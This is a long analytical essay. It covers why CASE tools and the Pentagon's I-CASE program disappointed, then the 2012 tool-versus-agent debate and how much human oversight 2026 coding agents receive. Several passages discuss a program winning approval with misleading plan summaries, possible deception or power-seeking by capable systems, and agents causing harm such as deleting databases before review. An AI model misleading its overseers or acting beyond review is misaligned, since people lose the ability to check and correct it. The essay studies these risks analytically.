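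The surveys agree better on how little of the work involved the tools. INPUT (1993) interviewed 54 departments that were customers of two leading suppliers, and more than two-thirds used the products on most new projects. But in many organisations new development took only 10% to 20% of the effort, and maintaining old programs took most of the rest. If a department spends 15% of its effort on new systems and uses CASE for 70% of that, the tools support about 10% of its work, about the same share as in the American survey that Jones cites.

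Even 10% may be too high, because the projects that used CASE tended to be small. Only about one firm in five had most of its developers using the tools. A fifth of customers of the less integrated of the two products admitted to having shelfware, software they had paid for but did not use. About 30% of all the departments said they used CASE for maintenance, but they mostly meant slightly better debugging aids.

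Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, studied the gap between acquiring a technology and deploying it, which they called an assimilation gap. They found a very pronounced gap for CASE and more moderate ones for relational databases and fourth-generation languages. They also warned against inferring from sales that an innovation will become widely used.

### The Pentagon's standard toolset

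The US Department of Defense tried to avoid scattered use by making one toolset, I-CASE, compulsory. A February 1992 policy required every military department and defence agency to use it for all information systems that its own staff developed. The planned contract ran for two years, with eight one-year options. It committed Defense to spending only $20 million, but could exceed $1 billion if Defense used every option.

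GAO's *Defense Is Not Ready to Implement I-CASE Departmentwide* (1993) found little evidence that CASE tools improved quality or productivity. It also cited an estimate that CASE failed in 80% of the organisations that introduced it, because of poorly integrated tools, inadequate training, and a lack of standards or methods. GAO took the estimate, which came from industry experts, from a Defense briefing and did not explain what counted as failure. In *CASE*, Smyth (1997) cites earlier reports that about a third of users abandoned their package within two years. Both figures could be right if many organisations kept the tools but got little out of them.

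Defense replied that the software literature was full of articles documenting substantial gains, and that the studies GAO relied on had found real benefits, though the evidence so far was only anecdotal. GAO answered that it had never meant to imply that the tools could not help, and pointed to Defense's own risk assessment of April 1992, which stated that no objective evidence showed gains for every organisation that had adopted CASE. That is a weak admission, since hardly any technology helps everyone who buys it, but Defense was about to require the same tools everywhere and needed to know which of its programmers would benefit.

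The Defense Department planned 28 pilot projects that could have helped show whether I-CASE was effective, but their purpose was to promote it by producing early successes. The department preferred small or medium-sized projects that would take 6 to 12 months, and no pilot would use the full range of tools. An official told GAO that the pilots were not meant to test I-CASE's effectiveness because the department expected it to work.

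Small pilots were a poor way even to promote CASE tools. Guinan and colleagues later found that the tools were hardly worthwhile on small projects. A shared repository is also most valuable when many projects use it. A disappointing pilot would have been weak evidence against using I-CASE throughout the department, and a successful one would not have shown that the whole toolset worked.

GAO wanted Defense to limit purchases to the pilots, include large projects in those pilots, and assess each group of programmers before buying anything. Defense objected to the limit in writing. But in May 1993, a month before GAO published the audit, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered a limit and decided to wait for the pilots' results before going further.

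In April 1994 Logicon received a ten-year contract worth $670 million. *Defense drops bomb on lofty I-CASE plan*, an article in the trade newspaper GCN, describes how it went wrong. Suppliers who wanted to sell a tool through the contract first had to integrate it with Logicore, Logicon's development environment and repository, and a Defense board could veto the addition. Many Defense programmers already used IEF, the Texas Instruments toolset, but the effort to add it went on for nearly a year, partly because the board insisted on full integration. Users also complained about high prices, especially when the tools had to run on Sun workstations.

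After a meeting in November 1995, the Defense Department dropped its plan for a mandatory standard. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, said that continuing would be "a waste of critical dollars". Logicon was to become largely a reseller of separate tools, and programmers could buy directly from the tools' makers if that was cheaper.

Paul Strassmann, a former Pentagon chief information officer and an early champion of I-CASE, thought the Defense Department had abandoned the most important part of the program. He saw the goal as improving the department's programmers' skills through standard training and a common way of working. He called the new arrangement "a bazaar where you can buy anything". Others considered the original plan far too ambitious. One tool vendor said nobody in industry had managed a fully integrated environment on that scale.

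Strassmann had a good argument about training, since the experts behind the 80% estimate had named inadequate training and missing methods among the causes of failure. But the poor execution was partly a consequence of pursuing a single integrated toolset. Somebody had to keep out products that did not fit, which delayed the tool many programmers already wanted. Defense could have taught a common method without requiring a common toolset.

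### What did a company have to change to use the tools?

A company that did not already follow the method behind a CASE tool had to adopt the method as well as the tool. *Radical and Incremental Innovations in Systems Development* (Orlikowski, 1991) compared two companies that had introduced similar integrated toolsets.

The first, which she calls SoftCo, was a software consultancy with 13,000 consultants. It had used its own development method for more than a decade, documented it in fourteen volumes and taught it to every employee. SoftCo built its tools around that method and required them on all large projects. Its developers had to learn to operate the tools, but not a new way of thinking about software. Orlikowski found in 120 interviews that SoftCo's structure, culture and way of working stayed much the same.

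The second, ChemCo, was a chemical and petroleum company with about 320 people in its computing division. Its developers had used a mixture of methods or none. Its records were so disorganized that one employee said it had as many customer databases "as Kellogs has cornflakes". Managers wanted a single set of data for the whole company, so they introduced the tools together with information engineering, the method behind toolsets such as IEF.

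ChemCo's developers now had to start from the company's data rather than from the steps of a business process. Project teams spent considerable time negotiating what shared data meant, which nobody had needed to do when each department had its own system. The computing division mostly coped with the change, after reorganising itself, training its developers and hiring expensive consultants.

The other divisions were more resistant. Managers who were used to paying for systems that served their own departments did not want to pay for data that everyone would use, and some did not want to share their data at all. The tools worked much as they did at SoftCo, but the plan they belonged to required the rest of the company to change too.

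*CASE Tools as Organizational Change* (Orlikowski, 1993) describes the difference between SoftCo and ChemCo as one between incremental and radical change. That difference helps explain why buyers learned so little from a good demonstration. SoftCo had to pay for the tools and some training, but ChemCo also went through arguments over who owned the customer records. We can't tell from two companies how common either experience was, and ChemCo's difficulties came from its data plan as much as from the tools.

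Even a company willing to change may find that a CASE tool's method suits some of its work badly. In *The Bounding Effect of IS Design Tools*, Ariav and Orlikowski (1989) argued that a development method limits the vocabulary of design, meaning which things count, and controls how designers work. For example, a tool that begins with a data model is convenient for a stock-control system but less so for a program that mainly performs a complicated calculation on a few numbers.

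### Why did managers buy tools that developers did not use?

The people who chose the tools often did not have to work with them. *Studies from the literature*, a 1998 summary of research, lists five differences that Premkumar and Potter found between companies that adopted CASE and those that did not. Adopters had someone who championed the product, strong support from top management, and less technical expertise, and they believed that CASE was better than other technologies and worth the money.

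Lack of expertise could be a reason to buy CASE tools, since weaker departments had more to gain from a tool that made up for missing skills. But CASE was badly suited for this. Jones called it a benefit multiplier rather than a benefit generator, because it mostly made an existing process more efficient and did little for departments with a poor one.

Buyers had little reliable evidence to correct their expectations. Suomi, who studied a Finnish insurance company as it began using CASE tools, found that most published accounts were enthusiastic statements by computing managers, with little or no data. These managers had usually approved the purchase.

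Developers had to put in work before they saw the benefits. Jones noted that many tools brought no noticeable benefit until the repository contained a reasonable amount of information. Somebody had to enter that information and keep it consistent, often for the sake of later projects. At CCHA Housing, a British housing association with only six analyst-programmers, each modeller built a separate model. The association then had to combine the models and sort out the duplicates, and decided it should have appointed a database administrator at the start.

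Another organisation spent about £300,000 on IEF over eighteen months, then stopped generating applications with it and used it only for initial planning. Its technical development manager had no complaint about the tool itself. The department had underestimated the costs, the upheaval, and the training and consultancy it would need, and regretted starting.

INPUT described a vicious circle in which companies used CASE only partially, so it never showed clear results. Managers then gave it low priority, problems stayed unsolved, and use stayed partial. In 1991 INPUT had graded organisations on their readiness for CASE and given them an F for defining success. Without a definition, a department could not show that the tools deserved more support or should be dropped.

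Diagramming aids were the most popular CASE tools but may have been among the least rewarding. In Butler Cox's project data, productivity was generally lower on projects that used front-end tools and higher on those that used code generators. Diagramming packages were cheaper and easier to try, so many companies probably first experienced CASE through the tools that saved the least time.

### Tools that did not fit together

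Different suppliers' tools were hard to combine, partly for lack of agreed standards. According to GAO, about 250 efforts to set standards for connecting tools were under way at one point, 19 of them directly concerned with CASE. Defense named four standards that it thought would work. GAO replied that three were only proposals. The fourth covered only the connection between a tool and its host computer, whereas I-CASE needed to connect tools to each other and to a repository.

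Poor links between tools limited even successful users. Smyth studied a Queensland government department that the supplier itself had recommended as a success. The department used a front-end package designed to work with other companies' code generators. Its developers considered the connections inadequate, so they used the package only for analysis and design. They valued the shared documentation it produced, and the director of computing said they had got their money's worth. (The department's quality policy also required staff to use the package, so their continued use is not proof that they all liked it.)

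When a design tool does not generate the program, its diagrams can stop matching the code. Suppose a payroll program fails and a programmer fixes the code without updating the diagram. The diagram no longer describes the program. After many such repairs, people stop trusting the diagrams and see updating them as paperwork. Toolsets such as IEF avoided this by generating the program from the model, but programmers who edited the code by hand lost their changes the next time they generated it.

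None of the surveys measured how often this happened, so how much it contributed is uncertain. But the conditions for it were common. Many departments spent most of their effort on maintenance, and they rarely did it with the tools that held their designs. INPUT also found in 1993 that no tool for networked applications automatically carried design information into the program, so a person had to do it and could introduce differences between the design and the program from the start.

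### The move away from mainframes

The big CASE toolsets served mainframes and minicomputers, but in the early 1990s companies were moving new applications to client/server systems, in which networked personal computers share the work with a central machine. INPUT expected client/server systems to overtake mainframes and minicomputers for important new applications by 1995.

A supplier of mainframe tools could concentrate on IBM and perhaps one other manufacturer. For client/server systems, INPUT listed seven operating environments, eight databases and nine graphical interfaces, which in theory made 504 combinations. Many would have been impractical, but nobody knew which would win, and no supplier could afford to support more than a few. The tools also didn't help developers decide which part of an application should run on which machine.

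Business departments were also gaining more say over applications. In companies with revenues above $1 billion, 62% of the computing departments INPUT interviewed said business departments now made more of the decisions about applications than computing departments did. Business departments preferred systems they could control and install quickly, even if a company-wide system would have been better in theory. They had little reason to spend years building a repository for everyone else, and many could buy a finished package instead.

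The shift away from mainframes helps explain why CASE did not recover, but it is a weaker explanation for the early disuse. Companies were already leaving the tools unused when large business systems still normally ran on mainframes. The tools' other problems might have eased as teams gained experience and suppliers improved the links between products, but by then much of that experience applied to a shrinking part of the market. INPUT thought mainframe CASE might soon have repaid the investments of the 1980s if central computing departments, its main customers, had not been losing authority.

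### Was CASE a failure?

Some of the original products survived. IEF, since renamed Gen, can now generate Java and C# as well as COBOL. *Transforming information systems development through computer-aided systems engineering (CASE)* (2000), a study of one organisation, found that an I-CASE toolset could improve both the development process and the resulting system. This study and Smyth's show that the tools could work well in a suitable setting, but not how common such settings were.

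The idea of building software from a model also survived. In model-driven development, people describe a system without reference to a particular computer, and software turns the description into a more specific model and then into code. Low-code platforms do something similar with forms, rules and visual components. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) traces a line from CASE through both approaches to AI agents that generate programs.

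GeneXus is Di Santi's main example. Developers who use it maintain a description of a business application's data, rules, transactions and reports, and the platform generates the program from that description in a language such as COBOL or Java. The developers do not normally read the generated code. GeneXus comes close to the aim INPUT described for CASE in 1988. Di Santi argues that such generators are reliable because their models are narrow and formal, which would also help explain why they suit business applications better than software in general.

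Notations also lasted. The Unified Modeling Language, which became an industry standard in 1997, gave suppliers a common set of diagrams for object-oriented software. This solved part of the standards problem, but two tools that draw the same symbols can still be unable to exchange a complete design. Many teams use such diagrams only to explain ideas, not to generate programs.

Other functions became ordinary parts of programming tools and lost the CASE label. Programmers now expect their tools to build screens, check names and types for consistency, and generate routine code. In 1993, INPUT had advised suppliers to put CASE techniques into other products and services. Unlike I-CASE, many of these functions are useful to a single programmer, who can use a screen builder without persuading the finance department to share its data.

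CASE was only partly responsible for these later tools. Compilers already checked programs for errors, and programmers would probably have wanted screen builders even if nobody had invented a central repository.

I-CASE at the Pentagon and the forecast that specifications would replace most coding can fairly be called failures, but the word fits ordinary purchases less well. If about a third of users abandoned their package within two years, about two-thirds kept it, and some, like the Queensland department, were satisfied. Many of the others who kept it used it to draw diagrams for a few new systems but did about nine-tenths of their work without it.

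## What separates a tool from an agent?

Most expert systems gave advice, and most CASE tools carried out people's designs. A 2026 coding agent can do both, so the usefulness of the old booms as a reference class depends on how much that difference matters. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have argued about a closely related distinction since 2012.

### Karnofsky's two programs

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Karnofsky thought it had assumed without argument that an AGI would act on its own. The relevant part of his critique, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, compares two programs with the same first step:

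- A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it has. It then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or choose another route. A self-driving car would make a similar calculation and then drive the route.

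Karnofsky thought a tool would be far safer than an agent. A tool's instructions are to report the highest-scoring action, not to bring about a high score, so he saw no reason to expect trickery. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but the user would have a chance to notice.

He also thought tools should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did, and such software kept outperforming people in new fields. He suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent program has to list and score possible actions before carrying one out. If so, programmers could always make it display the scored actions instead of carrying one out.

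Some critics objected that a program may need to act just to gather data. Karnofsky answered that a tool could recommend collecting more data, and that people could stop reviewing a given kind of request once they had seen it was safe. He accepted that some programmers might build agents to get ahead of rivals, but considered this a reckless departure from normal practice.

### Is a plan on a screen any safer?

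Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that showing the user a plan is much harder than it sounds. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for it is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced program might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, and if no biologist could verify that the protein would fold as predicted, users would have to take the advice on trust.

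Stuart Armstrong developed this objection in *Tools versus agents*. The best plan for a large goal would probably be a long list of small actions, such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician, so people would have to judge it by the program's summary. If programmers score summaries by whether people approve of them, a disastrous plan with a pleasant summary will score well. Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent. Its one clear advantage was that people would stop carrying out a plan if they saw halfway through that it was harmful.

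A commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque program, although many AI systems stored their knowledge in a form people could read. The objection was fair in 2012, and expert systems would have been good examples. It is much weaker for language models, because nobody can read their billions of numerical settings as a list of rules.

Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the user's approval. People notice the software that requires their input and overlook the rest. He thought designers usually leave people out of these decisions because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

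His examples are good evidence that people stop approving routine, predictable actions. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar actions with serious consequences, the kind that worried both men.

### Why might agents win anyway?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that agents would displace tools even if tools were safer. One reason is that people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive.

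Another reason is speed, by the same arithmetic that limited the benefits of code generators. Suppose a task takes ten minutes of computing and ten minutes of waiting for a person's approval. Making the computer ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11, and 91% of that is waiting. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the program gets faster.

People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won from around 2007, and people now mainly prepare opening moves.

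Gwern's more ambitious claim was that agents would also be more intelligent, because a program learns more when it can choose what to try next. In a clinical trial, for example, researchers who analyse results as they arrive can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. A coding agent benefits in a similar way when it runs a program and reads the error message.

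Gwern added a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and it leaves out the damage the agent may do while learning. A hospital could accept every step of the proof and still prefer a tool. Gwern himself expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents in some fields.

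### When does advice become action?

Google Maps only gives directions, but if enough drivers follow them, it can move a traffic jam from a main road to a side street. Gwern described such drivers as appendages of the software. When a user always accepts a program's advice, the program is in effect acting through the user, and nobody can tell from its code whether this is happening.

Coding agents make this easier to study, because many of them ask permission before running a command or changing a file. With each request, the agent briefly works like Karnofsky's tool, proposing an action and leaving the decision to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

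That does not prove they approve without thinking. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If refusals were spread at random, a user who refused 3% of requests would still refuse at least one in 46% of tasks with 20 requests. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse would be more useful to know, but the approval rate doesn't show it.

Developers' own accounts are less reassuring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample was not representative,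 and people may misjudge their own habits, but they seem more likely to understate carelessness than to invent it.

One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Armstrong's problem with summaries can therefore arise in ordinary work, without a superintelligent program or any deception.

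### Scales instead of two categories

Engineers were grading automation long before the debate over tools and agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The scale runs from a person making and carrying out every decision to a computer doing everything, including deciding whether to tell anyone.

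Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, which they named after the user's role. They illustrated all five with the same model, the same software and the same request, for help in understanding how generative AI had affected the American economy:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
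| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can watch or switch it off |

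The model is the same in every row, so Feng and colleagues concluded that autonomy is a design decision. A highly capable agent can still have low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action.

Commercial products are spread across these levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Chat assistants that waited for the user after each turn were at levels 1 to 3, while browser agents, which operate websites for the user, were at levels 4 and 5. Some business agents started work when an email arrived or a database changed, and ran without human involvement. ChatGPT Agent could operate at more than one level, answering a question at level 1 or taking actions on websites at level 4.

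A single scale also combines kinds of authority that a program can have separately. In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds: authority to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start new tasks, and to reorganise how people and programs work together. They contrast current AI with earlier software tools, including CASE, which left authority with people. But when they turn the four kinds into levels, one level grants both the authority to break down tasks and the authority to start new ones, so a program with only one of these has no obvious place on the scale.

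Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent and noted that leading companies emphasise different properties. OpenAI's definition focuses on completing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's focuses on language models directing their own work. Some older definitions are much broader. Lassiter and Bent describe "reactive" agents, which respond to events with condition-action rules. Production rules can have the same form, so an expert system connected to a valve could count as an agent under such a definition.

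### Four questions to ask about any system

It is often more useful to ask who does what than whether a system is really an agent. Four questions cover most of the differences described so far:

1. Who starts the task?
2. Who chooses the steps?
3. Who carries them out?
4. Who checks before the result takes effect?

Karnofsky's distinction is about the third question, and much of the later argument has been about the fourth. The table lists typical answers for five systems. MYCIN never entered routine use, so the answers for it describe how its builders meant it to work.

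| System | Who starts the task? | Who chooses the steps? | Who carries them out? | Who checks first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | A physician | The program chooses the questions and recommends drugs | The physician | The physician |
| XCON | Digital's staff, with a customer's order | The program works out the configuration | Technicians assemble the computer | At first, a former technical editor; later, staff reported faults |
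| CASE code generator | A developer | Developers, in the design; the generator follows a fixed procedure | The generator writes the program | Developers test the program |
| Code completion | A developer, by typing | The developer; the model suggests the next few lines | The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion | The developer |
| Coding agent, 2026 | Usually a person, sometimes another program | The agent, within its instructions | The agent edits files and runs commands | A person, automated tests, another AI system or nobody, depending on the settings |

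MYCIN chose a treatment but could not administer it. The code generator produced a whole program, but only by translating decisions that developers had already entered. A coding agent both chooses the steps and carries them out, which none of the other four systems does.

An agent can use the result of one step, such as a failed test, to choose the next. IEF's generator could not change the design in response to a failed test, and MYCIN received no information about whether the patient recovered unless somebody typed it in.

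Answers to the fourth question vary most among coding agents. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. An AI code-review company sponsored the survey, so the figure may be high. A person may also review the code.

The answers also depend on the user. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. The remaining 70% included measurement error and differences in how individual developers treat particular kinds of work. Two companies that buy the same agent may therefore give it quite different amounts of autonomy.

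### Capability, independence and impact

A capable system does not have to be independent, and an independent one does not have to be capable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, graded systems separately on four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the power to affect the surroundings. Goal complexity covers how far a system can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. Each scale runs from 0 to 5:

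| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to other software | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores much lower on everything else. The Waymo car is more autonomous than either language model but less general. Two researchers assigned these scores using their own judgement. Another pair might change some of them by a point, but the broad differences would probably remain.

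Efficacy depends partly on where a system operates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same score to a program with limited power over physical objects and one that has moderate power but can act only through people. Efficacy therefore measures what a system could affect rather than its actual impact.

The older systems show that potential and impact can be very different. MYCIN did well in its test but had almost no effect on patients' treatment. XCON also depended on people to carry out its work, yet it probably saved Digital a great deal of money. A system can also be independent without being very capable. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision.

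Independence does not guarantee impact today either. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents increased coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

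In practice, the three properties influence one another. People are more willing to leave an agent alone when it rarely fails, and an agent that nobody has to watch can do more work. But forecasters should still estimate them separately. For example, a forecast that agents will soon complete week-long tasks is about capability. Forecasters would still need to estimate whether companies will let agents work for a week without checks, and how much the economy will change if they do.

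### Was the 2012 prediction right?

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the forum post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked how well the predictions of Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern had held up. One commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could.

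At that point the leading products fit the description of a tool well. A user typed a question, the model returned text, and the user decided what to do next. The models had also become remarkably general by learning mainly to predict text, with little practice at acting in the world. This counts against Gwern's claim that agents would be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful.

By December 2026 this had changed, most clearly in software. Developers usually propose changes to a shared program through pull requests, which others can review before the changes go in. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The figure counts proposed changes, whether or not they were accepted, and doesn't measure their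 size. But agents could hardly have reached that share if using them were still unusual.

People are also approving fewer of the steps. Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which Claude Code works without asking a person about each action, the default on most of its subscription plans. It says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product, and the customers who chose auto mode may already have been the most enthusiastic. Even so, the change closely fits Gwern's argument. Human approval was slow and added little, so the company removed it from the normal routine.

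Other companies' figures support this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October, double the share in March.

Karnofsky was right that very general AI could work as a tool, and his default picture held for the first popular language models. However, it was wrong about where AI was heading. His prediction was about AGI, and people still disagree about whether any current system qualifies, but the trend since 2023 has clearly been towards agents.

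His two-step description has also aged badly. It assumes that a program can finish calculating before anything happens. A coding agent often can't work out the whole job in advance, because its next step depends on what it finds in a file or which test fails. To keep a person in charge of every action, it has to stop dozens of times, and the user sees a series of small requests instead of one plan. Karnofsky had suggested that people could gradually stop reviewing requests that proved safe. He expected this to be a minor adjustment to a tool, but people have done it, and it has been one of the main ways tools became agents.

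Yudkowsky was right that getting human approval would often seem more trouble than it was worth. But the agents he and Karnofsky argued about chose every action to maximise a single measure, unlike the agents of 2026. Developers give a coding agent instructions in ordinary language, and it usually interprets them sensibly. Commenters had already noted this about ChatGPT in 2023, though some warned that more capable systems might still deceive people or pursue power.

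### What still speaks for the tool view?

People have kept some control over an agent's results even as they give up control over its steps. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that developers still use manual checks to decide which code goes live. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, and 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that, across millions of interactions, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often.

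Some evidence suggests that agents have not made reviewers careless. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers on projects without agents, so something else was probably responsible. Chen and Stratton found that agents made reviews slower. The two studies covered different groups of developers, which may explain why their findings on speed differ.

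For the job as a whole, a pull request works much like Karnofsky's tool. The agent may take hundreds of actions that nobody approves, but reviewers decide whether to accept the finished code. This is a sensible compromise when reviewers can understand the code and mistakes along the way do no harm. But an agent can delete a database or send a password to an outside service before the review, and the code it submits may show no sign of it.

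The tool view also still works as a recommendation about what to build. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that even very advanced AI need not be a single mind pursuing goals, and Feng and colleagues' levels suggest that developers can still choose how much independence to build in. Karnofsky's argument that tools are safer did not depend on his forecast, and if it is right, the spread of agents is a reason to worry.

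Users want some of the same protections. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. An undo button would restore much of what Karnofsky valued in a tool, because the user could still reject an action after the agent had taken it. It would work well for file edits, but not for an email that someone has already read.

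## Did people in the 1980s misjudge how independently these systems could work?

Most buyers in the 1980s knew that a person would be using the program. The language of the time gives some support to the idea that the disappointments came from mistaking tools for agents, with people expecting the programs to work alone and losing interest when they needed supervision. But buyers were much more wrong about how much work it would take to keep the program useful and how little of the job it would cover.

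### "Thinking" computers and a talking program

The Associated Press article that carried the $126 billion forecast for "thinking" computers also mentioned a Pentagon project for an unmanned tank that could "see". It said AI programs differed from ordinary ones because they processed information in the "enormously complicated" language Lisp. Writing a program in Lisp does not make it reason any better, but readers could easily have concluded that these machines did something close to thinking.

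The article's examples were more modest. Users of Palladian's Financial Advisor had to supply information about their company and its plans, "reams of it, in some cases", before the program recommended anything. Westinghouse had a system that monitored steam turbines, alerted managers to problems and suggested solutions. Ford had ordered a program that would approve credit applications, which comes closer to replacing a decision-maker, but only for one narrow, routine decision. Some companies hid their use of AI from clients for fear that the public would imagine computers running wild, so they had a reason to play down how independent their programs were.

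SHRDLU, a famous demonstration program that Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 MIT thesis, probably misled more people than any advertisement did. The user typed English sentences about coloured blocks on a simulated table, and the program moved the blocks with an imaginary robot arm. It could answer whether any object was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing supporting it. It also worked out what words such as "it" referred to, pointed out ambiguous questions, and answered questions about its own earlier moves. This was possible because the simulated world was so small that Winograd could write a separate piece of code for each verb.

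For decades, textbooks reprinted extracts from a long dialogue between Winograd and SHRDLU. According to Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that SHRDLU had never worked reliably, even on tasks with blocks. Readers saw only exchanges that succeeded, so they could not tell how close the program had come to failing.

Specialists were less easily misled. *Understanding Lisp Programs* (1974), an MIT working paper, called SHRDLU impressive but nowhere near the intelligence that AI researchers were aiming for. It reported that Winograd and others saw complexity as the barrier, because the number of relationships between a program's parts grows faster than the number of parts. For example, ten parts can form 45 pairs, but a hundred can form 4,950, so programmers could have 110 times as many connections to get right.

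### McDermott's renaming test

In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later warned of an AI winter, complained that researchers were misleading themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his example of a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, and so assumes that the program understands when that still has to be shown. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether anybody still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

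He also criticized a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, takes his test a step further and replaces every label with a meaningless code. The program runs exactly as before, but nobody reading it could tell that it was about happiness.

The same thing happens to the rules for the household heating system. Rule 2 infers a leaking valve from lost water and a damp patch. After renaming, it becomes "if G1 and G2, then G3". The engine still reaches G3, because it only matches symbols. Only the householder, who looks under the radiator and types the answer, connects G2 to actual dampness.

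McDermott's test is a good defence against claims that a program understands something, but it does not show that the program is useless. Digital could have renamed every symbol in XCON and still got the same orders, as long as someone translated the labels on the diagrams. The complaint also wasn't mainly about independence, since a programmer can name a loop UNDERSTAND in a program that does nothing until a person gives it an instruction.

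McDermott's paper also describes a mistake more relevant to forecasting, in which a researcher lists the faults of a program's first version and then behaves as though the second version already exists. Anyone who forecasts from such a list will count improvements that nobody has made. Paine (2009) particularly enjoyed this description in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post named after the paper. McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he described.

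### Who did the work around the program?

Knowledge engineers also constantly had to decide which situations deserved a rule, such as a damp patch, and which did not, such as a spilled bucket. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who did long fieldwork among them, argued in *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) that they used the word "work" very selectively. They left out parts of their own jobs when describing them, and they studied experts in the same way. The resulting knowledge base was incomplete, and the system failed in real situations.

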